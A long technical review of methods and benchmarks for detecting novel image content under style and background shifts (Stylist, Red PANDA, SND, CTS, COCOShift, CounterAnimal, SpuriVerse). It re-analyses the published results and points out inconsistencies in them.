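Smeu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 8%. That figure comes from normalised kNN on fMoW, whose score rises from well below chance to almost exactly chance after losing 95% of its features. The gain therefore doesn't show that the detector has learned to recognise new kinds of building.

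The gains on COCOShift are more useful, because kNN already works there. But normalising the vectors raises kNN from 79.8 to 86.2, more than Stylist achieves, and needs no environment labels. After normalisation, deleting features with Stylist doesn't improve kNN any further. Normalisation is therefore worth trying before Stylist, although it makes kNN much worse on fMoW.

On DomainNet, kNN gains too little to matter and stays near chance. A slightly larger network, ResNet-34, gains more on fMoW, from 61.9 to 65.6, but nothing on DomainNet. With CLIP features, the gain on COCOShift shrinks to 0.4 points.

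### Are the environment labels needed?

Smeu and colleagues compared Stylist with six other ways to rank features. Two of them also use environment labels. InfoGain measures how much a feature reveals about the environment, and the Fisher score measures how well it separates environments. The other four use only the feature values. PCA loadings rank features by their contribution to the main directions of variation, and dispersion is the ratio of a feature's arithmetic mean to its geometric mean. These are the kNN scores on COCOShift:

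| Ranking | Environment labels | Balanced | Level 75 | Level 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | No | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 |
| Stylist | Yes | 83.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| PCA loadings | No | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Dispersion | No | 84.1 | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| InfoGain | Yes | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Fisher score | Yes | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.8 |

The two rankings left out, by variance and by mean absolute difference from the average, also change nothing.

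PCA loadings beat Stylist by 1.1 points on the balanced data, tie with it at level 75 and trail it by 1.4 points at level 95. PCA therefore achieves most of Stylist's gain without labels, at least on this dataset. Labels seem to help when landscapes have unequal numbers of images, probably because the landscapes with the most images dominate PCA, while Stylist gives every pair of landscapes the same weight.

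InfoGain uses the same labels as Stylist but barely improves detection, so the way a method uses the labels matters a lot. Scale may explain the difference. Doubling a feature's values doubles its Wasserstein distance between landscapes but doesn't change its mutual information with the landscape. Stylist therefore tends to delete features that vary between landscapes and cover a wide range, and these have the most influence on the distances that kNN uses.

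Another experiment suggests that scale is only part of the reason. Smeu and colleagues replaced the Wasserstein distance with the symmetric KL divergence, which compares the shapes of two distributions and depends much less on their scale. The gain at level 95 fell from 5.3 to 3.1 points. On fMoW, the same change raised the score from 60.3 to 61.3. Deleting the features with the largest variance would be a useful control, but the published variance ranking treats those features as informative.

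Smeu and colleagues also compared Stylist with ordinary PCA, which replaces the features with combinations of them instead of selecting a subset. Stylist did better on all three datasets, and applying PCA to the features that Stylist kept improved the results further.

### Do the deleted features carry style?

To check the ranking directly, Smeu and colleagues split each balanced COCOShift training image into its object and its background. They ran the network on each and joined the two vectors, so they knew half of the features came from the object and half from the background. The top 40% in Stylist's ranking were all background features.

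This confirms that the score works when style and content occupy separate features. But InfoGain and the Fisher score were 99.1% and 99.7% accurate in the same test, and neither improves detection. So passing the test doesn't guarantee a useful ranking on real features, where a single feature can depend on both style and content.

A second test used ordinary, unseparated features. A classifier identifying which of the nine landscapes an image showed came close to its maximum accuracy with only the top 5% of features in Stylist's ranking, but needed far more when features were chosen at random. Choosing features by Fisher score worked worse than choosing them at random. Smeu and colleagues suggest that the Fisher score fails because it relies on distances in the whole feature space, where style and content are mixed.

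They also looked at the images that most strongly activate some of the top-ranked features. On DomainNet, these were sketches and quickdraw doodles, although neither style was in the training set. This suggests that differences between seen styles can help find features that respond to unseen ones, but the evidence is a handful of selected examples.

These tests show that the deleted features contain style information, but those features may also contain a lot of information about the object. Training a second classifier to identify the object from them would show how much of that information Stylist removes.

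### How many features should stay?

Stylist ranks the features but doesn't determine how many to delete. On COCOShift, the best share to keep was 40% for the balanced version, 10% at level 75 and 30% at level 95. Smeu and colleagues found these shares by checking results on the test set. A real user couldn't do that, so they repeated the choice with a validation set in seen styles:

| Training set | Share chosen on validation set | ROC-AUC | Share chosen on test set | ROC-AUC |
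|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10% | 83.2 | 40% | 83.5 |
| Level 75 | 10% | 84.7 | 10% | 84.7 |
| Level 95 | 25% | 85.0 | 30% | 85.1 |

The choice makes little difference, changing ROC-AUC by at most 0.25 points (the paper reports this as a variance of at most 0.015). A validation set in seen styles is therefore enough on COCOShift, even though it can suggest a very different share.

Choosing the share by ROC-AUC requires labelled novel images, as did choosing the detector settings in the 2022 iWildCam study. Smeu and colleagues list choosing the share without supervision as future work. They also report this comparison only for COCOShift. The fMoW and DomainNet scores are the best found on the test images, and they can't be lower than the scores with all the features, because keeping them all is one of the options. A gain of 0.2 points on DomainNet is therefore very weak evidence that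 Stylist helps there.

### Does a skewed dataset spoil the ranking?

Stylist uses the training images twice, once to rank features and once to train the detector, so a researcher can skew the data for one step and keep it balanced for the other. The two papers on Stylist reach opposite conclusions about skewing the data for the ranking step.

The workshop paper by Smeu and colleagues reports that skewing the data used in the ranking step greatly harms the results, while skewing the detector's training data has very little effect. Their longer paper reports that more skew in the ranking step improves Stylist's performance. Both papers find that, at every level of skew, deleting some features works better than keeping them all.

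The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Workshop paper | Longer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Detectors | Average of one-class SVM, LOF and an angle-based detector | Mostly kNN |
| Highest level | 100% | 95% |
| COCOShift images | 34,800 to 43,600 | 18,052 to 22,549 |

Stylist is likely to cause harm at the 100% level, where it has only farms and mountains to compare and so can't find features that respond to forest or bare rock. Any harm at lower levels must have another cause, because all five landscapes remain.

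It is harder to see why skewed data would improve the ranking. The extra sampling noise in the thinned landscapes may be part of the reason, because it raises the scores of features with a wide range even if they don't respond to the landscape. Deleting these features could help kNN simply because they dominate its distances, so it might not help the workshop paper's other detectors.

Ranking the features on the smaller balanced training sets suggested earlier would separate the effect of noise from that of imbalance. Running both sets of detectors on one version of COCOShift would show whether the choice of detector matters.

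### Removing a labelled factor

Stylist can only keep or delete existing features. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) retrains the network so that its features no longer depend on a factor the user wants to ignore. Its example is a detector of traffic violations. If all the taxi drivers in the training videos are women and all the bus drivers are men, the detector may flag a woman driving a bus even if she commits no violation. The paper calls such cases pseudo-anomalies, meaning familiar attributes in a combination absent from training.

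Each training image needs a label for the unwanted factor, such as "photo" or "sketch", but no label for its content. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, Red PANDA combines three goals:

- Push apart the vectors of different images, but only when they share the same label. Photos are contrasted with photos and sketches with sketches.
- Keep the vectors of two altered copies of the same image close together.
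- Train a second network to rebuild the image from its vector and its label.

The first goal spreads the vectors for photos and the vectors for sketches each evenly over the whole space, so the two groups have the same distribution. The third goal preserves information about content. The vector doesn't need to contain the label, because the second network already receives it. A kNN detector then scores the vectors.

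Cohen and colleagues point out that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient. The network could place photographed boots where it places sketched sandals, and photographed sandals where it places sketched boots. The two distributions would match, but the network would represent a sketched boot like a photographed sandal. In practice, they say, the network often does place sketches and photographs of the same kind of object together.

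Style labels may be easy to obtain. CLIP distinguished photos from sketches in a shoe dataset with 99.97% accuracy. But that distinction is unusually easy, and CLIP might not do as well at identifying which hospital produced a tissue slide.

### Knowing only the number of backgrounds

*Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* presents SND, a method that requires even less information. SND needs the number of backgrounds in the training set but not the background of each image. It splits each feature vector into a subject part and a background part, and trains the two parts to carry as little information about each other as possible while still allowing the image to be rebuilt from both together.

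Nothing so far determines which part should hold the background, so the two could swap roles. SND therefore models the background part as a mixture of K clusters, where K is the number of backgrounds. This only works if the subjects don't also form K clusters. With three backgrounds and nine normal digits, the numbers differ, but with nine backgrounds, nothing would distinguish the two parts.

On digits with an unseen green background, SND had an average ROC-AUC of 82, compared with 65 for GNL and 49 for invariant risk minimisation followed by a density estimate. On the kitchen utensils in Kurcuma, SND scored 70 and GNL 61, while the other methods were all near chance. GNL did better than SND on four of the nine utensil classes.

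ALAD, an older detector, scored only 18 on the digits, which casts some doubt on that test. Reversing its scores would give 82, the same as SND. Either the scores had the wrong sign or some simple property separates the held-out digits in the wrong direction. On Kurcuma, ALAD scored 49, so reversing its scores would barely change the result.

### Creating novel examples

All these methods learn what varies among normal images. Mirzaei and colleagues also give the detector artificial examples of new content, without using environment labels. Their method, called CTS in their code, works as follows:

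1. Use a pretrained classifier to map which pixels matter most to its output, once for the original image and once for a lightly altered copy. Multiply the two maps, so that only regions important in both stand out.
2. Choose a window that covers 20 to 50% of the image and place it where the combined map has the highest total.
3. Apply two harsh distortions to this region, such as elastic warping, and paste it back. The result counts as novel.
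4. Apply light changes, such as colour shifts, to both the normal and the artificial novel images without changing their labels.
5. Train a final layer on a pretrained teacher network to separate the two groups. Train a student network to match the teacher on normal images and to differ from it on artificial novel ones.
6. At test time, use the mismatch between teacher and student as the novelty score.

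Given a photograph of an intact hazelnut, step 3 produces a damaged hazelnut on the same background, which is new content in a familiar style. Step 4 produces an intact hazelnut in different colours, which is familiar content in a new style. A detector that relies on style gets both cases wrong.

Mirzaei and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the distance between artificial and real novel content. Artificial examples made by distorting normal images therefore suit defects and tumours, which often look like local damage to something normal. They are a poorer substitute for different kinds of objects, as when a warped pizza stands in for a laptop.

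### Results on twelve pairs of datasets

They trained CTS on normal images from one dataset and tested it on that style and on a second, shifted one. The last column shows the best of ten other detectors in the new style, chosen separately for each row:

| Test | Change of style | CTS, usual style | CTS, new style | Best other, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Street photos to a computer game | 92.9 | 84.2 | 70.5 |
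| Camelyon17 | Different hospitals | 75.0 | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Brain tumours | Skull visible to skull removed | 98.2 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Chest scans | Different collections | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| White blood cells | Low to high resolution | 88.8 | 72.1 | 60.8 |
| Skin disease | Different collections | 90.7 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Eye disease | Different collections | 96.1 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| MVTec | Altered backgrounds | 94.2 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
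| VisA | Altered backgrounds | 89.3 | 82.1 | 70.1 |
| Waterbirds | Land to water | 76.5 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| DiagViB digits | Colour, size, position and other factors | 93.1 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
| DiagViB clothing | The same factors | 92.1 | 78.7 | 74.5 |

CTS leads in nine of the twelve tests. In the new style, it averages 76.6, compared with 63.9 for the best single competitor. In the usual style, the paper claims an improvement of 6.7 points, but its averages show a lead of 5.1 points over the best competitor, GLAD.

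RD4AD's score on brain scans falls from 98.6 to 43.7 when the scans no longer include the skull. A detector trained only on scans with skulls may learn a shortcut, treating the skull as part of what makes a brain normal.

Part of CTS's lead on MVTec and VisA may come from the test design, because the shifted images include light alterations to the background and CTS trains on light alterations. But CTS still averages 74.8 on the seven tests with natural style changes, and no competitor exceeds 64.

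### Which part of CTS matters?

Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method. These are averages over the five datasets common to the experiments (MVTec, driving, digits, Waterbirds and brain tumours):

| Version | Usual style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial novel images, ordinary teacher-student training | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| Distortion of a random region | 85.3 | 73.0 |
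| Distortion of the whole image | 87.6 | 75.6 |
| No classification task for the teacher | 84.8 | 72.7 |
| Ordinary teacher-student loss | 85.7 | 70.2 |
| Full method | 91.0 | 79.7 |

With light alterations alone (first row), the detector is not far above chance in a new style. Most of the improvement comes with the artificial novel images and the training built around them. Finding the right region adds about 7 points compared with choosing one at random, probably because a random window often damages only the background, so the detector learns that a changed background means novelty.

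Distorting the whole image works better than distorting a random part because it always changes the object. The paper reports an average of 65.9 for whole-image distortion over ten datasets, but the ten scores in that row average 73.0. Using the correct average reduces the advantage of distorting only the core region from 11 points to about 4.

The artificial images also have to keep the original style. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced their artificial images with ones from large generative models, the average score in new styles over seven datasets fell from 79.9 to between 64 and 69. They think the generated images looked too different from the training data, which let the detector separate the two groups by style.

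### A "correlation strength" that runs backwards

For CTS, Mirzaei and colleagues define "correlation strength" as the percentage of training images in the shifted style. A strength of 5% means 95 images in the main style for every 5 in the shifted style. A higher value therefore means a weaker link between style and normality, whereas a higher correlation level in COCOShift means a stronger one.

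These are average scores in the new style for MVTec, VisA and driving:

| Detector | Main results | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSAD | 61.9 | 56.7 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| Transformaly | 58.6 | 54.8 | 62.9 | 67.9 |
| ReContrast | 57.0 | 52.9 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| GNL | 60.4 | 58.7 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| CTS | 84.6 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 89.0 |

Every detector improves when the share of unlabelled normal images in the new style rises from 5% to 20%, and the four competitors gain more than CTS. Adding some of these images is therefore a simple way to make almost any detector more robust, though the competitors at 20% still score well below CTS at 5%.

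The paper gives the share of shifted images in the main results as zero in two places, but according to its description of the datasets, shifted images equal to 5% of the training set were added to each one. Neither figure fits the scores well. If the share was zero, adding 5% of the new style made all five detectors worse, and if it was 5%, the first two columns should be nearly equal, but they are not. Comparing scores within one column is therefore safer than comparing the main results with the others.

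### What does each method need to know?

| Method | Information about style | Changes the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Stylist | Environment of each training image | No |
| PCA loadings | None | No |
| Red PANDA | Value of the unwanted factor for each image | Yes |
| SND | Number of backgrounds | Yes |
| GNL and FiCo | A choice of alterations that preserve content | Yes |
| CTS | A choice of light and harsh alterations | Yes |

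Stylist, EA-MoCo and the penalty that Carvalho and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 all need environment labels. Stylist and PCA loadings need a way to choose how many features to keep.

Methods without environment labels still rely on assumptions about style. Colour shifts are a sensible mild alteration for hazelnuts, but they would teach a detector of unripe fruit to ignore the colour differences it should detect. Environment labels make it possible to learn from the data what varies, whereas alterations require someone to decide this in advance and be able to simulate it. Turning a photograph into a convincing sketch, for example, is much harder than changing its brightness.

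*NFAD* (2026), a method for industrial inspection, also models chosen kinds of unwanted variation. On AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft engine blade photographs with real differences in how they were taken, it reports a ROC-AUC of 91.0, against 75.7 for FiCo and 84.6 for the best competitor. It also reports robustness to a shift it didn't model, so the method may not need a complete list of expected changes.

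The comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues is a weak test of whether environment labels help. They gave Red PANDA the labels, and it averaged 63.7 in new styles, 13 points behind CTS. But most of their training sets contain only one style, or one style and a small share of another, and labels are of little use when nearly every image has the same one. Only four of the tests clearly include several environments in training: Camelyon17, Waterbirds and the two DiagViB datasets.

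| Average in the new style | Four tests with several training environments | Other eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| CTS | 74.7 | 77.6 |
| Red PANDA | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| UniAD | 59.3 | 66.2 |

When the labels distinguish between environments, Red PANDA comes within about 3 points of CTS and beats every other method in the comparison. Stylist was designed for the same situation, but Mirzaei and colleagues did not include it. Running it on these four datasets, with and without vector normalisation, would show whether deleting features from a frozen network can work as well as retraining a network.

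## Do results on synthetic images carry over to real ones?

Stylist's most useful gains come from COCOShift, where the objects are cut-outs pasted onto landscapes. To see whether such results hold for other images, we can compare how the same feature extractors rank on synthetic and real datasets. Smeu and colleagues ran plain kNN on features from five networks and reported these ROC-AUC scores on unseen styles:

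| Network | COCOShift, level 95 | DomainNet | fMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96.7 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
| CLIP | 94.5 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| ALIGN | 89.6 | 60.6 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.9 | 51.1 | 61.9 |

BLIP-2, CLIP and ALIGN learned from images paired with text, and the two ResNets from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

### Do the datasets rank the networks alike?

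Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). With n networks and d for the difference between a network's two ranks, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The networks rank in the same order on COCOShift and DomainNet, except that the two ResNets swap places, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.9. Between COCOShift and fMoW, it is −0.7. Choosing a network by its COCOShift score would mean picking BLIP-2, which is also the best on DomainNet but scores 3.3 points below ResNet-34 on fMoW.

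The two real datasets, fMoW and DomainNet, also produce different orders, with a correlation of −0.6, so the synthetic images alone don't explain the mismatch. COCOShift predicts the order on DomainNet much better than fMoW does.

Five networks are too few to do more than illustrate the problem. If the networks were ranked at random on a second dataset, 5 of the 120 possible orders would give an agreement of 0.9 or higher, and 14 would give −0.7 or lower. The networks also fall into two families, so they are not five independent cases. On fMoW, ResNet-18 and BLIP-2 score less than half a point apart, as do CLIP and ALIGN. Swapping the order within both pairs would change the agreement from −0.7 to −0.3.

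The detectors show a similar pattern. With ResNet-18 features, normalised kNN comes first on both COCOShift and DomainNet, followed by LOF, plain kNN and the one-class SVM. But the four detectors score so closely on DomainNet that the matching order could be luck. On fMoW, normalised kNN comes last, and the agreement with COCOShift is −0.4. These comparisons leave out kNN+ because of the doubtful rows in the published table.

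### Why might fMoW reverse the order?

One possible reason is that satellite images differ a lot from the captioned pictures on the web, so CLIP may have learned little about what distinguishes a hospital from a prison when seen from above. This conjecture doesn't explain why the ResNets did better, since ImageNet also consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground. The ResNets would need some other advantage, such as features that preserve more of an image's texture. Comparing networks trained on satellite images with and without captions would help to test this.

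The image-text networks do better than the ResNets on DomainNet, probably because their training data already included many images in the "unseen" style, since captioned sketches are common on the web. The ResNets were trained mainly on photographs.

On COCOShift, their lead may also owe something to the CLIP filter, as mentioned earlier.

### Is the problem solved or the dataset too easy?

BLIP-2's 96.7 leaves little room for improvement on COCOShift. The gains from Stylist shrink accordingly:

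| Network | Gain from Stylist | Room for improvement | Share of the room gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 26% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 18% |
| ALIGN | 0.1 | 10.4 | 1% |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 5.5 | 7% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3% |

The stronger networks had less room to improve, but that explains only part of this. ALIGN had half as much room as ResNet-18 and gained almost nothing. If Stylist had closed the same share of the gap for the stronger networks as it did for ResNet-18, ALIGN would have gained 2.7 points and CLIP 1.4. Their remaining errors may have little to do with landscapes. Some could come from pictures with no clear answer, such as a laptop in an orchard full of apples.

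On DomainNet, however, where no network scores close to the maximum, CLIP gains 0.8 points and BLIP-2 gains 0.7, compared with 0.2 or less for the ResNets. These gains are too small to show much, but they don't suggest that Stylist generally helps weaker networks more.

Stronger features seem to have solved COCOShift but not robust novelty detection in general, since the same BLIP-2 features score only 65.1 on DomainNet and 58.6 on fMoW. But the datasets differ in how similar their classes are, as well as in how their images were made. COCOShift separates food from electronics and kitchenware, whereas the random splits of the other two separate mugs from cups and airports from hangars.

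Researchers could test how much the split matters without making new images, by applying COCOShift's split to DomainNet. DomainNet contains all of COCOShift's 22 classes except oranges and bowls, if "wine bottle" counts as a bottle. The training set would be photographs, paintings, clipart and infographics of food, and the test set would be sketches of food and gadgets. If BLIP-2 then scored above 90, the random split would be the main reason for its low score. Researchers could also make COCOShift harder by holding out a few of the ten foods as novel, so that a detector has to tell an unfamiliar fruit from familiar ones.

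### What can a composed image show?

The argument for composed images is that they isolate one cause. A dataset builder can put the same pizza on a glacier and on a farm, so any change in its score must come from the new background or from how well the pizza blends into it. Photographs of animals in two habitats differ in light, distance and pose as well as background.

Composed images also make two checks easy, because building COCOShift already produces the images they need. The first is to run a detector on the landscapes alone, each labelled by the object later pasted onto it. The ROC-AUC should be near 50%, and a higher score would mean that the backgrounds reveal which pictures are novel. The second is to run the detector on the cut-outs over white, which would show how well it recognises the content without a landscape.

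There are three main objections:

- **Pasting leaves traces, such as hard edges.** In COCOShift, though, the normal and novel objects are both cut-outs, so an edge alone can't separate them. Subtler differences could, for example if cut-out laptops usually carry indoor light and cut-out apples don't.
- **Only one kind of style changes.** COCOShift varies the landscape but not the camera, the season or the manner of depiction. A builder can add further factors, but only those that someone has thought of.
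- **The builder chooses the correlation.** A level of 95% may be stronger than anything in real data, or the chosen pairs may be ones that no network would meet.

Images from text-to-image models, such as those in Spawrious, have no cut edges, but the models may add their own patterns. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) generates pairs of images whose captions differ in a word or phrase, and aims to keep incidental features the same in both. Such pairs would suit a test of new content in a familiar style if the generator leaves the background unchanged.

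### Grading real images by style and content

A benchmark can sort existing images by how unfamiliar they are instead of composing new ones. IS-OOD, from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, does this with ImageNet-21K, which includes many classes absent from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The benchmark tests out-of-distribution detection with a ResNet-50 classifier trained on those 1,000 classes.

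The 64 subsets described earlier depend on separating style from content in CLIP's features. The method learns this separation from text, because captions are easy to edit. It compares, for example, "a photo of a dog" with "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and learns to rotate the feature vector so that one half changes with the object and the other with the style. It then applies the same rotation to image features.

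Real collections contain few drastic changes in style, so the benchmark also includes a generated set, Syn-IS, with styles ranging from realistic photography to paper cut-outs. The table shows the average change in each detector's ROC-AUC, in points, when the content or the style becomes one level more unfamiliar. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network.

| Detector | Content, real | Content, generated | Style, real | Style, generated |
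|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +5.6 | +2.3 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 | +2.7 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | +2.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Less familiar content makes detection easier in both sets, so this result carries over. The effect of style does not carry over, because for three of the four detectors, a less familiar style makes detection harder on real images and easier on generated ones. Over the full range of eight levels, the Mahalanobis distance's score falls by about 14 points on real images and rises by about 20 on generated ones.

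According to the paper, mild changes of style blur the content, while drastic ones look novel in themselves. This explanation fits the results, but a level such as 5 may not mean the same thing for real and generated images, because the benchmark grades real images by their own features and generated ones by the text of their prompts.

A higher score that comes from unfamiliar style also doesn't count as success at robust novelty detection. The familiar images in this test are always ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a detector can score well by flagging every paper cut-out as novel. Adding paper cut-outs of familiar objects would reveal this mistake and require only new prompts.

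### Natural backgrounds: CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal tests classification, not novelty detection, but it uses unedited photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations.
2. Remove unclear or wrongly labelled photographs by hand.
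3. Label each background as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, grass or water.
4. Run one CLIP model on the photographs. Keep animals whose accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds, and call the best background "easy" and the worst "hard".

The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used in step 4 recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy falls from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones.

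That fall is partly due to the selection, so results from the other models are more informative. Accuracy falls by 7 to 24 points for the other CLIP models and by 8 to 20 points for models trained on ImageNet. Larger CLIP models generally lose less accuracy, but more training data alone makes little difference.

CLIP loses a similar amount of accuracy on composed images. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognises 88.3% of the waterbirds in Waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, a fall of 18 points. On CounterAnimal, OpenAI's CLIP models lose between 13 and 24 points. The match may be a coincidence, since choosing between two kinds of bird is a different task from choosing among 1,000 names, but these results don't suggest that pasting birds onto backgrounds exaggerates the problem.

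### How natural are the correlations?

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the easy backgrounds are the common ones. For each animal, they searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 best matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list.

These counts give only a rough estimate of natural correlation levels because they come from 100 search results. Prairie chickens appeared on grass 61 times and on snow once, a level of 98% if we ignore other backgrounds. Water snakes appeared in water 34 times and on the ground 29 times, or 54%. The levels in COCOShift, from 50% to 95%, therefore seem plausible.

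Researchers can also set the strength of the correlation in natural photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) takes pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one background, a correlation of 100%. The test set mostly shows each animal on the other's background. This method avoids pasting, but it only works for combinations that someone has photographed.

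### Is the background to blame?

Two later papers question what CounterAnimal measures. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of the drops in accuracy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that splitting the photographs by a model's accuracy doesn't show whether the background caused the errors. It introduces a dataset of controlled variants, COVAR, and tests 18 CLIP models on it.

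In natural images, an animal's appearance can change along with its background. The CLIP model used for selection recognises 87.8% of vultures in the sky but only 41.8% in trees. Vultures in the sky have their wings spread, while those in trees are perched and perhaps half hidden by branches. These differences could make vultures in trees harder to recognise even if the background had no effect. Pasting the same vulture onto both backgrounds would show whether the background matters, which is a good reason to use composed and natural images together.

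### The model that selects the images affects the result

Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in place of CLIP. This changed which backgrounds counted as easy and hard, and with them which models looked robust. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in points:

| Model | Trained on | Selection by CLIP | Selection by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
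| ResNet-50 | Images and text (OpenAI) | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Images and text (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | Images and text (LAION) | 30.2 | 19.7 |

The ImageNet model is more robust in all three pairs when CLIP is the selector, but less robust in all three when ResNet-50 is. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two families learn different spurious features, so each needs its own test. Prompt wording also affects the results, since averaging over 80 prompts instead of using one reduced the fall from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the CLIP model used as the selector.

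This suggests that COCOShift's filter may also bias results, but in favor of the selecting model. The direction should be reversed because COCOShift keeps pictures on which that model succeeds, whereas CounterAnimal uses backgrounds on which its selecting model fails. A ten-point effect, like the one in the table, would be large enough to explain much of CLIP's lead over the ResNets on COCOShift.

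The conclusions of other studies also depend on where their test images came from. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well a model separates true images of a class from misleading ones and finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than classifiers trained on fixed features. Its misleading images include 50 known artefacts from ImageNet, which may favour CLIP. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show a spurious cue and compares 89 models. Classes that cause problems for one model tend to cause problems for another, with an average correlation of 0.69. Models therefore share many weaknesses, but not enough to use one model's errors as a substitute for another's.

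### Real and generated images of the same correlation

SpuriVerse, the benchmark in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, allows the most direct comparison because it has both real and generated images for each of 124 spurious correlations. It tests how well multimodal language models answer questions about images. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model has to name the weather.

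The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

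The benchmark compares 15 models, none newer than early 2025. These are the results for some of them, in per cent:

| Model | Real images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
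| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Every model does better on the generated images, which the paper attributes to their simpler scenes. The rank agreement between real and generated images across all 15 models is only 0.47. Nearly half of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o, which does badly on the real images because they were selected based on its errors. Without GPT-4o, the agreement is 0.71. Generated images therefore give a fair idea of how models rank on real ones, but not of their scores. There are only 124 real images, so each score on them has a standard error of about 4 points, which limits how closely any two rankings could agree.

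Training on generated images helps with real ones too. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated examples raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on real images of correlations absent from its training. Fine-tuning on real examples raised it only to 45.6%, but there were a tenth as many of them.

The model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse, rather than to look more carefully. That would fit the drop in its accuracy on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2%. Testing the fine-tuned model on the generated images without the misleading feature would help to distinguish the two explanations.

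### Benchmarks from 2026

The same difficulty in interpreting low scores arises with more recent benchmarks. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) introduces MR-Bench, which tests whether models can classify the sentiment of video clips. One part has 620 clips whose words suggest the wrong answer, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Every multimodal language model tested without extra training scores far below chance on this part.

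But a model that reads only the words and then reverses its answer scores 94.4%, so a high score could come from a shortcut as crude as the original. The paper recommends interpreting these results alongside those for 280 other clips, in which a facial expression or gesture, rather than the words, is misleading.

Real-image benchmarks can also contain unintended shortcuts, which are harder to find than those a builder put there. *ASTERISM* (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks, most of them designed to require several images. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. The audit also found 6.0% to be ambiguous or unanswerable.

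*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks whether medical question-answering models use the images they are given. It replaces each image with a blank one or one from another question, then measures how much accuracy drops. If accuracy barely changes, the model wasn't using the image. This resembles running a novelty detector on COCOShift's landscapes without the objects.

### A novelty detection test from natural photographs

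None of these benchmarks of natural correlations tests novelty detection, but CounterAnimal already has the images for a small test. It includes polar bears, arctic foxes and ptarmigans (a kind of grouse), each photographed on both snow and grass. A researcher could train a detector on bears and foxes on snow and treat the ptarmigan as novel:

| | Snow (seen) | Grass (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Bear or fox (normal) | Accept | Accept |
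| Ptarmigan (novel) | Flag | Flag |

Pooling all four groups would show whether the detector scores a bear on grass as more novel than a ptarmigan on snow. Holding out each animal in turn would make the result depend less on which animal is chosen. With a frozen feature extractor, the dataset's average of roughly 150 photographs per animal-background pair should be enough for a first comparison.

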